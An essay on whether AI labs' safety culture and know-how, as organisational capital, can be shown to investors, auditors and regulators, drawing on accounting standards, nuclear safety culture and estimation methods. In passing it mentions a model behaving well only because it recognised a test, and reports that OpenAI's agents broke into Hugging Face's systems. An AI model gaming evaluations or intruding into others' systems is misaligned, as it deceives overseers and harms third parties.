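# Organisational capital and AI safety: can an AI lab's safety culture and know-how be shown to investors, auditors and regulators?

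## What organisational capital is, and what it would mean to see an AI lab's safety culture

Organisational capital is the routines, systems, shared knowledge and working habits that let a firm get more from its people and equipment than a rival could with the same resources. Economists use the idea to explain why companies in the same industry perform so differently for years, even though they buy the same machines and hire from the same labour market. Accountants mostly leave it out of a company's accounts.

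AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, pose the same puzzle about safety. Suppose two labs own the same chips and publish the same safety policy. At one, an engineer who finds something odd in a test just before a launch delays it. At the other, she writes a note and the launch goes ahead. The second lab is more dangerous, perhaps much more, but neither its accounts nor its policy shows this. A lab's practice can also fall short of its policy. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reported that two researchers, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, think labs have many times left their internal safeguards undeployed. Chan and Manning have worked with people inside such labs, writing papers with senior researchers at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

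### Similar shops, different results

The standard example comes from retail. Any large retailer can rent big shops, fill them with shelves and hire cashiers. *The Valuation of Organization Capital* (Lev and Radhakrishnan, 2005) describes how Wal-Mart's checkout tills sent each barcode they read straight to the supplier, which took over most of the work of keeping the shelves stocked. A competitor with identical shops but a slower way of reordering would sell less from them. On this view, labour and machinery are commodities that earn at best a normal return, because every competitor can get them, and a firm's lasting advantage comes from how it combines them.

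Competitors can copy some of that advantage. J.C. Penney, another American retailer, later installed a supply system similar to Wal-Mart's. But much of the advantage stays with the company even when it hides nothing. Toyota's production methods were widely written about, and General Motors ran a joint plant with Toyota in California, yet Lev and Radhakrishnan still ranked the Japanese carmakers first for efficiency and quality after two decades of imitation. They argue that this is because part of the knowledge is tacit, meaning that people can use it without being able to write it down. Two producers with the same materials and information may in effect use different techniques because they understand the unwritten part differently. Below, "know-how" means practical knowledge of how to do something, partly written down and partly held by staff.

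Prescott and Visscher (1980), in *Organization Capital*, had earlier described the firm as a storehouse of information about its own people. The information is of three kinds: which worker suits which task, which workers do well together, and the skills that staff pick up on the job. A firm produces it as a by-product of working, and the process takes time. An online lecture, QuantEcon's *Organization Capital*, works through their model. A recruit has an aptitude that neither she nor her employer knows. She starts in a screening job, where each period of work gives a noisy reading of that aptitude, and the firm then moves her to one of two other jobs. Each extra period of watching improves the placement and lowers costs, though by less each time. A firm that grows fast has posts to fill and cannot watch for long. The number of periods it can afford is

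n = log(s) / log((1 − q) / (1 + g)) − 1

where s is the share of posts outside screening, q the share of staff who quit each period and g the growth rate. Put in the lecture's illustrative values, with half the posts outside screening and a tenth of the staff leaving each period, and a firm that is not growing can watch a recruit for about 5.6 periods. At 30 per cent growth the figure is 0.9.

The model concerns production costs, and an aptitude for detailed work differs from a willingness to delay a launch. Still, the mechanism carries over fairly well, because a firm that hires quickly has less time to learn whom it can trust with what. Seven people founded Anthropic in 2021, and it now employs more than 5,000. Three former employees and two other people who know the company told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious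 culture as it grew. Five anonymous accounts are thin evidence about a company of that size, but they fit what one would expect from the model.

A lab also cannot simply hire the missing capital from a rival. Part of what makes someone productive is knowing whom to ask when a problem comes up, and that knowledge is no use at another firm. Economists disagree about how much of the capital belongs to the firm. Lev and Radhakrishnan place it in the organisation, while Eisfeldt and Papanikolaou (2014), in *The Value and Ownership of Intangible Capital*, place part of it in key staff, who can demand a share of the cash it brings in. On their account, shareholders do not fully own the capital, and the firm's stock market value does not include all of it.

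### What the accounts record

A balance sheet lists what a company owns and owes on a given day. Its assets are the things it owns that will bring in money later, and its liabilities are its debts and other obligations. Book value is assets minus liabilities. An expense is a cost that the company deducts from this year's profit and that leaves no asset on the balance sheet. Market value is the share price times the number of shares, which reflects what investors think the company is worth.

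An imaginary lab has $200 million in cash and no debts. It spends $50 million on chips and another $50 million on the salaries of people who work out how to test its models, argue over the results and train their colleagues. Before any depreciation of the chips, the balance sheet now shows $100 million in cash and $50 million in chips, so book value has fallen to $150 million. The balance sheet includes the chips as an asset but leaves out the testing routine, because the salaries are treated as an expense, just as catering would be. The accounting standards have reasons for treating the chips and the routine differently. The accounts may not even show what the routine cost, since, as Lev and Radhakrishnan note, firms generally do not record the time that senior staff spend teaching junior ones.

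Now suppose investors value this lab at $400 million, or 2.7 times book value. Lev and Radhakrishnan take a high ratio of market to book value as a sign that investors see assets which the balance sheet omits. It is such a sign, but the $250 million gap includes everything investors hope for: future models, a famous name, customers who won't bother to switch, and possibly the testing routine. Investors' hopes also change faster than a lab's routines. Anthropic's market value was about $1.76 trillion after its first day of trading in November 2026 and, by Nolan's account, nearer $1 trillion nine days later.

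### Safety culture after Chernobyl

An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) coined the term "safety culture" in 1986 while investigating that year's Chernobyl disaster. Others began using the term before anyone had defined it precisely. In the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), the group defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure that nuclear safety issues have overriding priority and "receive the attention warranted by their significance". RSSB's *What is safety culture?*, a guide from the British rail industry's safety body, reports that no universal definition exists and lists several competing ones, including "the way we do things around here".

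The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adapted the IAEA's wording in its *Final Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011), which defines safety culture by a shared commitment "to emphasize safety over competing goals". The mention of competing goals is useful for AI because every organisation favours safety when it requires no sacrifice, so an organisation's safety culture shows only when safety conflicts with a deadline or with revenue.

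The Chernobyl investigators at first relied on what Soviet officials told them and put most of the blame on the operators. In 1992 the IAEA group reviewed the evidence again and shifted much of the blame to the reactor's design and the people who should have regulated it. Staff at another plant, Ignalina, had discovered the dangerous flaw in the control rods in 1983, but nobody had corrected it. Chernobyl's operators did not know the causes of a similar accident near Leningrad in 1975. The group wrote that many elements of a safety culture "seem to have existed in regulations", but the authorities did not enforce them. It concluded that the accident had "flowed from deficient safety culture" throughout the Soviet nuclear industry.

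An act can comply with the rules and cause no harm, yet still reflect badly on the people who did it. Before the fatal test described in that review, the operators switched off the emergency cooling system and left it off for hours. The rules allowed this, and the chief engineer had approved it. The group believed that it played no part in the accident, but still counted it as a sign of poor safety culture because the staff had treated a protective system so lightly.

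Four terms need keeping apart, and each has a counterpart in an AI lab:

- *Safety know-how* is know-how applied to safety. A tester may have learned, over many models, to sense when a model is behaving well only because it has recognised the test.
- A *safety practice* is an observable thing that people do for safety, such as a test, a review, an incident report or a delayed release. The safety report that OpenAI publishes with a major launch is one. A pause in training is another.
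- *Safety culture* is the shared habits and priorities that decide what people in an organisation do when safety conflicts with speed or profit. It settles whether anyone listens to the tester.
- *Safety outcomes* are the accidents, near misses and harms that happen, or fail to happen. In 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That was an outcome.

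A resignation in October 2026 shows how much the second and third can differ. David Robinson had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he left over the company's culture rather than a missing rule, because he thought the rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. OpenAI answered that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. That can be true even if Robinson is right about the culture. He is only one source, and people who resign in public are rarely neutral, but his work on the reports puts him in a good position to know how much they leave out.

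In passages that *Співробітник служби безпеки OpenAI звільняється, стверджуючи, що культура компанії «порушена»* (Сизов, 2026) gives in Ukrainian, Robinson wrote that OpenAI had thrived by trial and error, releasing products and then fixing what went wrong. He argued that this method guarantees occasional failures, which grow as the systems become more powerful, and cited the Hugging Face break-in as an example. If he is right, a clean record so far offers little reassurance. The IAEA group did think that a plant's safety record reflects its culture, but only "in the long term". An AI lab replaces its main product several times a year, while a nuclear plant runs for decades on more or less the same design, and a careless lab may have been lucky so far.

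Safety culture seems in most respects to be a form of organisational capital. It resides in habits, takes years to build, is largely tacit, and is probably diluted by fast growth. Safety know-how clearly fits the definition. The difficulty is what counts as "more" in "get more from its people and equipment". Lev and Radhakrishnan measure a firm's output by its sales. By that measure, a lab that delays a launch for a month has got less out of the same staff and chips, and much of the benefit of the delay goes to people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders. A measure built to detect habits that raise sales, as at Wal-Mart, could therefore miss those that lead a lab to cancel a launch, or count them as a defect.

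### Who is looking, and what they have to decide

Hours before Anthropic's shares began trading, its president, Daniela Amodei, said at the Nasdaq exchange that a "safety-first" culture set the company apart. The IAEA group had predicted a similar response from everyone in the nuclear industry who read its account of a good safety culture, "But this is what we do already". How much evidence an outsider needs beyond such a statement depends on what they have to decide.

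An investor has to decide what to pay for a share. For that purpose, culture is visible once it is *valued*, meaning that someone can at least roughly estimate how much it adds to future profits or the size of the losses it prevents. An investor can profit from an estimate that is more accurate than the market's, even without proof. Investors seem to undervalue organisational capital in general. *The Measurement of Firm-Specific Organization Capital*, an earlier paper by Lev and Radhakrishnan, found that they recognise its importance but do not fully price it in, which the two economists attribute to poor disclosure.

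An auditor has to decide whether to sign a conclusion about someone else's claim, so for an auditor visible means *verified* against evidence and criteria fixed in advance. No careful auditor would sign the sentence "this lab puts safety first". One might sign "this lab completed the review its policy requires before each of its last six launches", but that concerns a practice, and the IAEA group warned that good practices are not enough if people carry them out mechanically. The group's own questions go deeper, such as whether staff follow procedures strictly even when quicker methods are available, and whether they stop and think when something unforeseen happens. But the group offered these questions as an aid to self-examination and said outright that they were not a yes/no checklist, while an auditor would want something close to one.

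A regulator has to decide whether to permit something or penalise someone. For that decision, culture is visible when it is *enforceable*, meaning that the law contains a duty and the regulator can prove a breach of it. This test is harder to meet than it may seem. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its draft statement on safety culture, some respondents asked how it planned to enforce adherence. It replied that a policy statement is not a regulation, and that it could not treat this one as binding on the companies it licenses. So 25 years after Chernobyl, the agency that licenses every commercial reactor in the United States had defined a good safety culture and listed its traits, but had not made one compulsory.

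Culture can be visible in one of these senses and hidden in the others. Investors can pay for Anthropic's safety-first culture without anyone having checked it, and an auditor can confirm that a lab completed a year of reviews even if no investor factors them into the lab's value and no law requires them. The questions are whether an AI lab can show its know-how, practice, culture or outcomes to investors, auditors and regulators in a form good enough for the decisions each group faces, and how much it would have to reveal to its rivals.

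## Why accounting rules leave know-how off the balance sheet

The imaginary lab's balance sheet included its chips but not its testing routine, mostly because of two sets of accounting rules. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) writes the standards that listed companies follow in Europe and many other places. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes the American ones, which apply to Anthropic and to Google's parent company, Alphabet. *Recognition* means entering an item on the balance sheet with an amount. The alternative to expensing a cost is to *capitalise* it, which means recording an asset and spreading the charge over later years.

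### Four tests under the international rules

IAS 38, which dates from 1998, is the international standard on assets without physical substance. It traces back to a 1978 standard on research and development, according to the IASB's *IAS 38 Intangible Assets*. IAS Plus' *IAS 38 — Intangible Assets* gives three attributes such an asset must have: the company can identify it, controls it and expects future benefits from it. To recognise the asset, the company must also be able to measure its cost reliably, according to the accountants' institute ICAEW.

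An asset is identifiable if the company could separate it and sell or license it, or if it arises from a contract or other legal right. A patent is identifiable, and a written set of tests for dangerous abilities probably is too, because one lab could license it to another. A lab's habit of taking the test results seriously is not identifiable, because nobody could buy it separately from the lab.

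A skilled workforce usually cannot be recorded as an asset because the employer does not control it. Control means the power to obtain the benefits of a thing and, in the wording of PastPaperHero, a revision site for accountancy students, "to restrict others' access to those benefits". An employer has little of either power, because staff can resign and take their skill to a rival. *Recognition and Cost of Intangible Assets (IAS 38)*, a guide to the standard, describes training and staff expertise as the most common application of the control test. A football club that buys a player does meet the test, and records the transfer fee as an asset, because the player's registration stops him from playing for anyone else while his contract runs. No AI lab has that kind of hold on its researchers. In California, home to several of the largest labs, courts generally refuse even to enforce a contract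 that bars an employee from joining a competitor. Tacit know-how leaves with the employee, but know-how that staff have written down and that the law protects as a secret has a better chance of meeting the test.

The requirement for expected future benefits is a less obvious obstacle. IAS 38 counts lower costs as well as higher revenue, so avoiding an accident could in principle qualify. But the benefits must go to the company. If cancelling a launch prevents harm to thousands of people who could never have sued the lab, its accounts cannot count that as a benefit.

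The cost of know-how is also hard to measure, because testers acquire it while doing their ordinary jobs and no invoice or timesheet separates the learning from the testing. IAS 38 bars companies outright from capitalising brands, publishing titles and customer lists they have built themselves, on the reasoning that the cost of building them can't be separated from the cost of running the business. The cost of building a safety culture is, if anything, harder to separate than that of building a brand, because a brand at least has an advertising budget.

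Research and development have their own rules. A company must expense research because it cannot yet demonstrate any future benefit, as Moore Global's *IAS 38 Intangible Assets* explains. It must capitalise development once it can show six things: that finishing the project is technically feasible, that it intends to finish, that it can use or sell the result, how the result will bring in benefits, that it has the resources to finish, and that it can measure the spending reliably. It can capitalise only what it spends from then on, not what it has already expensed.

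### The American rules

Under ASC 730, the FASB's rule on research and development, American companies generally expense the costs of both, however promising the project looks. The main exception is equipment with some other future use, which they capitalise and then charge to research as it wears out.

A separate rule, ASC 350-40, covers software that a company builds for its own use, including software that customers use over the internet without taking a copy. CPA Practice Advisor's *FASB Issues Standard to Improve Internal-Use Software Guidance* explains that, under the older version of the rule, companies capitalised costs according to their nature and the stage of the project. That suited programmers who planned, built and maintained software in sequence, but companies that build, test and revise in short cycles had trouble identifying which stage they were in.

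WICPA's *FASB amends guidance on accounting for internal-use software costs* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the FASB removed all references to project stages from that guidance. A company now starts capitalising costs once management has authorised and committed to funding the project and the software will probably be finished and do its job. It cannot do so while significant uncertainty about the development remains, for instance because the software depends on novel features that nobody has yet shown to work. The amendment is compulsory for financial years beginning after 15 December 2027, and companies may adopt it earlier. Accounting Today's *FASB limits project on accounting for software costs* reports that the board had earlier decided to apply the research rule to software with unresolved high-risk development issues, a description that fits frontier models rather well. Under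 that rule, companies expense the costs.

### Five outlays of one lab

Suppose a lab spends money on five items in a year. The figures are invented, and the third column shows the likely result under either set of rules.

| Outlay | Cost | Asset it creates |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | $60 million | $60 million, shrinking each year |
| A training run on rented machines | $60 million | Usually none |
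| A year's salaries for a red team | $6 million | Usually none |
| An incident drill | $0.2 million | None |
| A smaller lab | $100 million | $100 million, much of it goodwill |

The servers are easy to account for. The lab owns them, has a receipt and could sell them. If it expects them to last five years, it charges $12 million a year against profit.

The training run may produce something worth far more than the servers, but the American rules still treat it as a research cost. Under IAS 38 the lab could capitalise the costs that come after it has shown that the model will work, but with a new frontier model it may not know this until the run is nearly over. The cost of adapting a proven model to a known commercial task is easier to capitalise. Alphabet's 2024 annual report counts the development costs of its general AI models among its shared research and development activities. Readers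 of Alphabet's accounts see these models chiefly as a loss, because those activities are the main item in a part of the accounts that runs at an operating loss. James Sharp's *Alphabet announces Q4 fiscal year 2025 results* reports that this loss was $5.9 billion in the last quarter of 2025, up from $2.8 billion a year before.

A red team is a group of staff who attack the lab's own models to find faults. Their pay is normally an expense. If a software project has passed the capitalisation threshold, the lab can add the pay of people who work directly on it, including testers, to the cost of the software. This records the program as an asset but leaves the testers' skill unrecorded. If the red team finds a serious fault, that is evidence that the project's uncertainties are unresolved, so good testing may delay the date when the lab can start capitalising the project's costs.

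The drill is staff training, which companies always expense, so cutting it would raise this year's profit by its full cost. The lab might keep a written plan from the drill, and any software it bought for the exercise could be an asset, but the balance sheet would not show that forty people now know whom to phone in an emergency.

### How the same know-how appears once somebody buys it

Only the smaller lab's know-how reaches the buyer's balance sheet, even though the buyer may already employ the same kind of red team and record its cost as an expense. Suppose the buyer pays $100 million. It first estimates what each identifiable item would sell for, such as $10 million for equipment and $25 million for technology. If there are no debts to subtract, the remaining $65 million is *goodwill*, the part of an acquisition price that the buyer cannot assign to separately identified assets. Goodwill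 includes the value of the staff, whom accountants call the assembled workforce, because neither rulebook allows the buyer of a business to list them separately.

Buying a company solves the measurement problem, because the two parties have negotiated a price, but the buyer still doesn't control the staff, who can resign. This is a large part of why their value is included in goodwill, the remainder of the price after identifiable assets and liabilities are accounted for.

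Some recent deals are mainly purchases of know-how. In a licence-and-hire deal, a large company pays a smaller one for a non-exclusive licence to its technology and hires its leading staff, without buying the company. On 24 December 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia announced such an agreement with Groq, a start-up that designs chips for running AI models. According to its *2026 Annual Report*, Nvidia bought no shares, existing products or customer contracts. It paid $13 billion at closing and owed another $4 billion within a year. It recorded $2.5 billion for the technology, estimated from what recreating it would cost, and $14.4 billion of goodwill, about 85 per cent of the total. Nvidia attributes the goodwill mainly to the workforce and to future development of the licensed technology. In the same financial year it recorded $6.4 billion of share-based pay for its own employees as an expense.

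US senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Nvidia about the deal, putting the price at $20 billion and saying that it appeared to be structured to evade antitrust regulators. Part of the difference between $20 billion and $17 billion may be pay that the new staff receive only if they stay. Accountants treat such pay as wages for future work rather than as part of the purchase price.

That distinction matters in Google's July 2025 deal with Windsurf, a maker of AI coding tools. Google paid about $2.4 billion, which The Decoder reports covered a licence and several years of pay for the people it hired. The research firm Sacra splits the sum into about $1.2 billion for investors and $1.2 billion for the pay packages of roughly 40 employees, or around $30 million each. If those people had to stay to collect the money, Google would expense it over the years they worked. Nvidia's payments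 to Groq, by contrast, produced goodwill. Two companies can acquire much the same thing, a group of engineers who know how to work together, and report it quite differently depending on how the contract divides the payment. AIwire (2025) places the Windsurf deal in a wider competition for staff and tools, alongside Google's $3 billion deal with Character.AI and Amazon's hiring of the founders of Adept.

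Goodwill is also a poor guide to whether a company keeps the know-how it bought. Companies test goodwill for *impairment*, a fall in value large enough to require a write-down, at the level of a whole division, and they do not check whether the acquired staff are still there. Nvidia put the Groq goodwill into its Compute & Networking division, and its annual tests may consist of reviewing matters such as market conditions and overall financial performance. The Groq engineers could gradually leave while the division prospered, and the $14.4 billion of goodwill would not change. Likewise, a lab could buy a rival with an excellent red team, pay extra for that team, disband it a month later and report the same goodwill.

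### Whether recognition would help

Baruch Lev has argued for years that companies should capitalise more of what they build themselves. In *The End of Accounting* (2016), he and Feng Gu argue that company accounts have become much less useful to investors, partly because companies expense the investments that now matter most. They also propose that companies report separately on their strategic resources rather than rely on the balance sheet alone.

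The red team shows what capitalising would change. Say the lab spends $6 million a year on it and spreads each year's spending over three years, beginning in the year it spends the money. After three years the annual charge is $2 million from each of three years' spending, or $6 million, exactly as if the lab had expensed everything. Profit is the same. The balance sheet now shows a $6 million asset, made up of $4 million from this year's spending and $2 million from last year's. (Economists do a similar sum from outside the firm to estimate organisational capital.)

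When the lab closes the team, next year's profit under expensing rises by the full $6 million, so the lab's reported results improve after a bad decision. Under capitalisation, the lab would have to check whether the $6 million asset still had any value and, if not, write it off. Profit would then fall in the year of the closure, and investors would see why. One analyst told the IASB's staff about a real case in which a company wrote down some older brands, investors took it as a signal that management had underinvested in them, and the share price dropped sharply. The analyst said this could happen only because the brands, which the company had acquired, were on the balance sheet.

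The case comes from the IASB's *Exploring user information needs* (2026), a staff summary of 22 discussions with share analysts between October 2025 and March 2026. The analyst was in a small minority. When the staff described a system in which companies would capitalise all the costs of developing intangible assets and write off the failures, almost everyone who considered it preferred better disclosure. The staff had put the idea mainly to analysts who struggled to connect spending with results or who wanted to judge how well companies invest. These analysts had the most to gain from the system, so their lack of interest carries more weight.

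Many of them worried that managers would choose which costs to capitalise and when to admit failure, that auditors would find those choices hard to check, and that comparisons between companies would suffer. Some said they would not trust capitalisation as a sign of progress, because managers are optimists. In the red-team example, the outcome depends on the write-off, and the person who decides whether the asset has lost its value is likely to be the person who closed the team. Lenders seem to be even warier. According to another IASB paper, credit analysts like IAS 38's restrictive tests as they are.

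Another analyst feared that visible write-offs would punish failure and discourage sensible risks. This objection is especially strong for AI labs, because write-offs could also discourage them from withholding dangerous models. Suppose a lab has capitalised its $60 million training run and then decides that the model is too dangerous to release. It must report a $60 million loss. Under the existing rules, the lab would already have expensed the run, so cancelling the launch would require no write-off.

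Opponents of recognition also say that the income statement already reflects the value of know-how. If know-how is any good it brings in profit, and investors can value the profit without a separate figure for its source. The IASB staff found that analysts do forecast the cash flows of the whole business and seldom try to value intangible assets one at a time. A few said that the accounts already contain the information they need, but almost all said that they often cannot connect spending on intangibles to what it achieves, in some cases because companies report it in totals that are too broad. The argument is weaker still for safety. The benefits of a good supply system show up in sales every week, whereas a good red team prevents accidents, and a lab without one may also report no accidents for years.

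Supporters of recognition have two arguments that do not depend on analysts. First, young companies whose main assets are intangible find it harder to borrow when lenders cannot see those assets. The World Intellectual Property Organization has made this argument, and the IASB staff cite it in a companion paper on the project's direction. Second, companies that grow by acquisition look different from those that build everything themselves, as Nvidia's accounts show. Both arguments are fair, but better disclosure would address much of each problem.

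Safety culture poses a more basic difficulty, because capitalisation records what a company spent. If two labs each spent $6 million a year on a red team, both would show the same $6 million asset, even if an engineer at one delayed the launch and an engineer at the other only wrote a note. A lab's willingness to listen to its engineers may cost nothing until it has to delay a launch.

### What the standard-setters are doing

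On 19 November 2026, 12 of the IASB's 13 members voted to take its review of IAS 38 further. According to the IASB's *Intangible Assets* (2026), it will start its review of the recognition rules by considering whether the complaints it has heard suggest that some of them are not working as intended, and will work on better disclosure largely in parallel. It has not yet decided whether to change the recognition tests.

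In their May paper on possible changes to the rules, the IASB staff leaned towards looking for fatal flaws in the present rules rather than rewriting them from scratch. One possible amendment would replace the requirement that benefits be expected with a lower threshold, the potential to produce them. Another would reconsider the ban on recognising brands and customer lists that a company has built itself. Neither would make a workforce qualify as an asset, because the employer would still not control its staff. Employee expertise falls under a separate topic, a "broader range of intangible items", which the board has postponed until other work is further along. The staff saw no reason to bring it forward, since analysts do consider expertise when they value companies but only a few wanted figures for it in the accounts. Some regard judging it as their own job. The staff also intend to draw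 on a set of British case studies that include the cost of training, the closest item in this work to an incident drill.

The American board has moved less. It asked for views on intangibles in December 2024 in FASB's *Recognition of Intangibles*, which reported that respondents to earlier outreach had disagreed about whether narrowing the gap between book and market value would help investors. Accounts of its meeting on 13 May 2026 differ. Bloomberg Tax's *Tech Innovation Accounting Project Tabled for Now by US Board* (2026) reports that the board voted against taking on a project about research and development, including the design and testing of AI tools. Deloitte's *FASB Holds May 13 Meeting* (2026) says that the board made no decisions on intangibles and suggested further research to its staff. On either account, companies must still expense research. Deloitte's *FASB Holds July 29 Meeting*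 (2026) reports that the board did agree in July to change the level at which companies test goodwill and how often they do so, which could affect how soon a company notices that a business it bought has lost value.

Neither board is considering a proposal that would put safety culture on a balance sheet. Investors could learn more about a lab's safety practice from disclosures of its spending. Some analysts who spoke to IASB staff wanted companies to report training costs separately, and an auditor could check a figure for red-team pay against the payroll. Analysts also recognised that detailed figures on AI projects could help competitors, and said companies tend to volunteer such detail only when it makes them look strong.

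In the US, a rule that the FASB issued in November 2024 will require companies to show how much of each expense line is employee pay. Nvidia plans to apply it in its annual report for fiscal 2028. A lab under the same rule would report a single pay figure for all its research staff, combining those who train models with those who test them for weaknesses.

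## Estimating organisational capital from outside the firm

Economists estimate the organisational capital missing from company accounts using figures that listed companies already publish. They add up what a company has spent on its organisation over the years, look for sales that its staff and equipment do not explain, or work back from the prices that buyers have paid for whole companies.

All of them rely on one line of the income statement, *selling, general and administrative expense*, or SG&A. This is roughly the cost of running a company rather than making its product. It normally includes advertising, head-office salaries, IT, staff training and consultants. Research usually has its own line, which matters a good deal for AI labs.

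### Adding up past spending

The simplest method treats an organisation like a machine that wears out. Some of it becomes useless each year, and some of the year's spending replaces or extends it:

stock this year = (1 − depreciation rate) × last year's stock + capitalised share × this year's SG&A

The capitalised share is the fraction of SG&A that the researcher counts as investment. Ewens, Peters and Wang (2019), in *Measuring Intangible Capital with Market Prices*, use Coca-Cola to show why only a fraction should count. The company reported $12.5 billion of SG&A in 2017. It spent about $4 billion of this on advertising and media, which may help sales for years, and $1.1 billion on shipping and handling, which helped only that year's sales.

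Suppose an imaginary company starts from nothing and spends $2 billion, $4 billion and $6 billion on SG&A in its first three years. In this example, 30 per cent of the spending counts as investment, and the resulting stock of organisational capital loses 20 per cent of its value a year.

| Year | SG&A | Left from last year | Added | Stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2bn | $0 | $0.60bn | $0.60bn |
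| 2 | $4bn | $0.48bn | $1.20bn | $1.68bn |
| 3 | $6bn | $1.34bn | $1.80bn | $3.14bn |

The arithmetic is easy, but the two percentages are largely guesswork. Published studies have used every pair in the next table.

| Capitalised share | Depreciation | Stock after year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | $2.10bn |
| 30% | 20% | $3.14bn |
| 30% | 15% | $3.25bn |
| 100% | 15% | $10.85bn |

The highest estimate is five times the lowest, and almost all of the difference comes from the capitalised share. Doubling the depreciation rate from 20 to 40 per cent only lowers the stock from $3.14 billion to $2.74 billion, because most of the company's spending is recent. Depreciation matters much more in an old company with steady spending, where the stock settles at the capitalised share times annual SG&A, divided by the depreciation rate. With a capitalised share of 30 per cent, SG&A of $6 billion a year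 supports a stock of $9 billion at 20 per cent depreciation and $4.5 billion at 40 per cent. AI labs are young and growing fast, so their estimates depend mainly on the capitalised share. Ewens and colleagues trace the usual figure of 30 per cent to a single study of six drug companies in 2006.

The opening stock is also a guess, unless the company began from nothing. When a company is older than its available accounts, Eisfeldt and Papanikolaou estimate the opening stock by dividing the first year's investment by the sum of the depreciation rate and an assumed growth rate of 10 per cent. That would give the imaginary company an opening stock of $2 billion and raise the year-three figure to $4.17 billion.

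Even so, the method seems to pick up something real. Eisfeldt and Papanikolaou report that companies with large stocks of organisational capital by this measure tend to be more productive than their inputs would suggest and to score better in surveys of management quality. They are also more than twice as likely to warn investors about losing key staff. We would not see these patterns if SG&A were pure waste.

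Investors also seem to earn more on such companies. The same two economists found in 2013 that organisational capital raises the return investors require by about 4.5 per cent a year. They explain the extra return as payment for the risk that key staff will demand more or leave. The underpricing that Lev and Radhakrishnan reported in *The Measurement of Firm-Specific Organization Capital* suggests another explanation, that the shares do well later as the value emerges. Better disclosure should raise the price of the shares if they are underpriced, but may not if the extra return pays for a real risk. Ewens and colleagues find a related pattern in share returns and consider both risk and slow market reaction as causes, but do not settle the question.

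### Sales that staff and equipment do not explain

Adding up spending can't distinguish money well spent from money wasted. An alternative is to begin with what a company produces. Lev and Radhakrishnan write a company's sales as

sales = A × equipment^b₁ × employees^b₂ × research^b₃

where the exponents describe how strongly sales respond to each input, and A covers whatever lets one company sell more than another with the same inputs. The obvious next step is to estimate the exponents from many companies and treat the unexplained part of each company's sales as its organisational capital. Lev and Radhakrishnan decline to take it, because the unexplained part also contains luck and every input that the equation omits. The economist Moses Abramovitz called a similar remainder, in studies of whole economies, "a measure of our ignorance".

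They tie A to SG&A instead. Part of A is common to all companies in an industry in a given year, and the rest grows with the company's own SG&A. They then predict each company's sales with and without A, and call the difference organisational capital. This difference is a yearly contribution to sales, so it can't be compared directly with a stock like the $3.14 billion above.

Their first version covered about 250 companies. For the 2005 version, they used 90,237 annual observations from 1978 to 2002 and found an average contribution of $96 million a year, which they put at about 4 per cent of sales. The contribution is negative in slightly under a quarter of cases. The average company's sales grew by $90 million a year, so by this measure organisational capital accounts for slightly more than all of the growth. Lev and Radhakrishnan take that as evidence of its importance. It may equally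 mean that the measure overstates the contribution, since the common part of A will include anything that lifts a whole industry's sales, such as a boom in demand.

Xerox is the best case offered for the measure's usefulness. Its sales grew until 2000, and its share price rose almost sevenfold from 1988 before collapsing in 2001 and 2002. Its estimated organisational capital had dropped to about $700 million a year in 1998, which would have given investors two years' warning. But the estimate had fallen much further before that, staying near $100 million from 1991 to 1994, and no collapse followed. An investor who sold then would have missed most of the rise in the share price.

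Their IBM example has an arithmetical error. With the printed coefficients, their formula gives IBM a negative contribution of more than $1 billion in 1998, but their table shows a positive one of $1.03 billion. It is unclear whether the error extends beyond this example.

The method has a more basic weakness in how it removes luck. Because both predictions rest on industry-wide coefficients, a company's actual sales in the current year do not affect its score. Scores therefore differ between companies mainly because their spending does. Two companies with the same sales last year, and the same growth since then in SG&A, equipment, staff and research, get identical scores however differently they are run.

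The equation would work even less well for AI labs. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. Much of the computing hardware behind that revenue belongs to other companies. An equation that counts only the equipment a company owns leaves the contribution of rented chips in the unexplained part, where it looks like good organisation. Tying A to SG&A would not fix this, because a lab's SG&A is likely to grow as it rents more computing.

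### Working back from what buyers paid

Ewens and colleagues wanted market evidence for the percentages that other researchers had assumed. They used the accounting quirk that put $14.4 billion of goodwill on Nvidia's balance sheet after the Groq deal. Goodwill and identifiable intangible assets, such as patents, together show what a buyer paid for everything intangible the seller had built or bought.

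The three researchers collected these prices by hand for 1,521 American acquisitions between 1996 and 2017. They looked up each seller's spending on research and SG&A over the previous ten years, then searched for the percentages that would turn that spending into capital stocks as close as possible to the prices.

The calculation for the imaginary company can be run backwards in the same way. At 20 per cent depreciation, $10.48 billion of its $12 billion of SG&A remains after year three. If a buyer pays $4.6 billion for its organisation, the implied capitalised share is 4.6 divided by 10.48, or 44 per cent.

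One deal is weak evidence, since the buyer may have overpaid or may have wanted something that only it could use. Ewens and colleagues use the movement of both companies' share prices around the announcement to estimate how much of the goodwill reflects overpayment or the particular match, and subtract that amount. The correction reduces goodwill by 34 per cent on average. Reducing the imaginary buyer's $4.6 billion by the same percentage would lower the implied share from 44 to 29 per cent.

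Acquisitions are also an incomplete sample, because buyers seldom want companies whose spending came to nothing. The researchers therefore added 479 companies that went bankrupt or were liquidated, and estimated the value of their intangible capital from the share of debts that creditors recovered. They had an exact recovery figure for only about a fifth of these companies and used industry averages for the rest.

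Their average capitalised share is 27 per cent, close to the figure from the six drug companies. But the share varies widely by industry, from 19 per cent for consumer businesses to 44 per cent for high technology and 49 per cent for healthcare. The imaginary company's stock would be $1.99 billion at the lowest share and $5.14 billion at the highest. Research loses value faster than most economists had assumed, by 33 per cent a year overall and 46 per cent in high technology. At the high-technology rate, it loses half its value in little more than a year.

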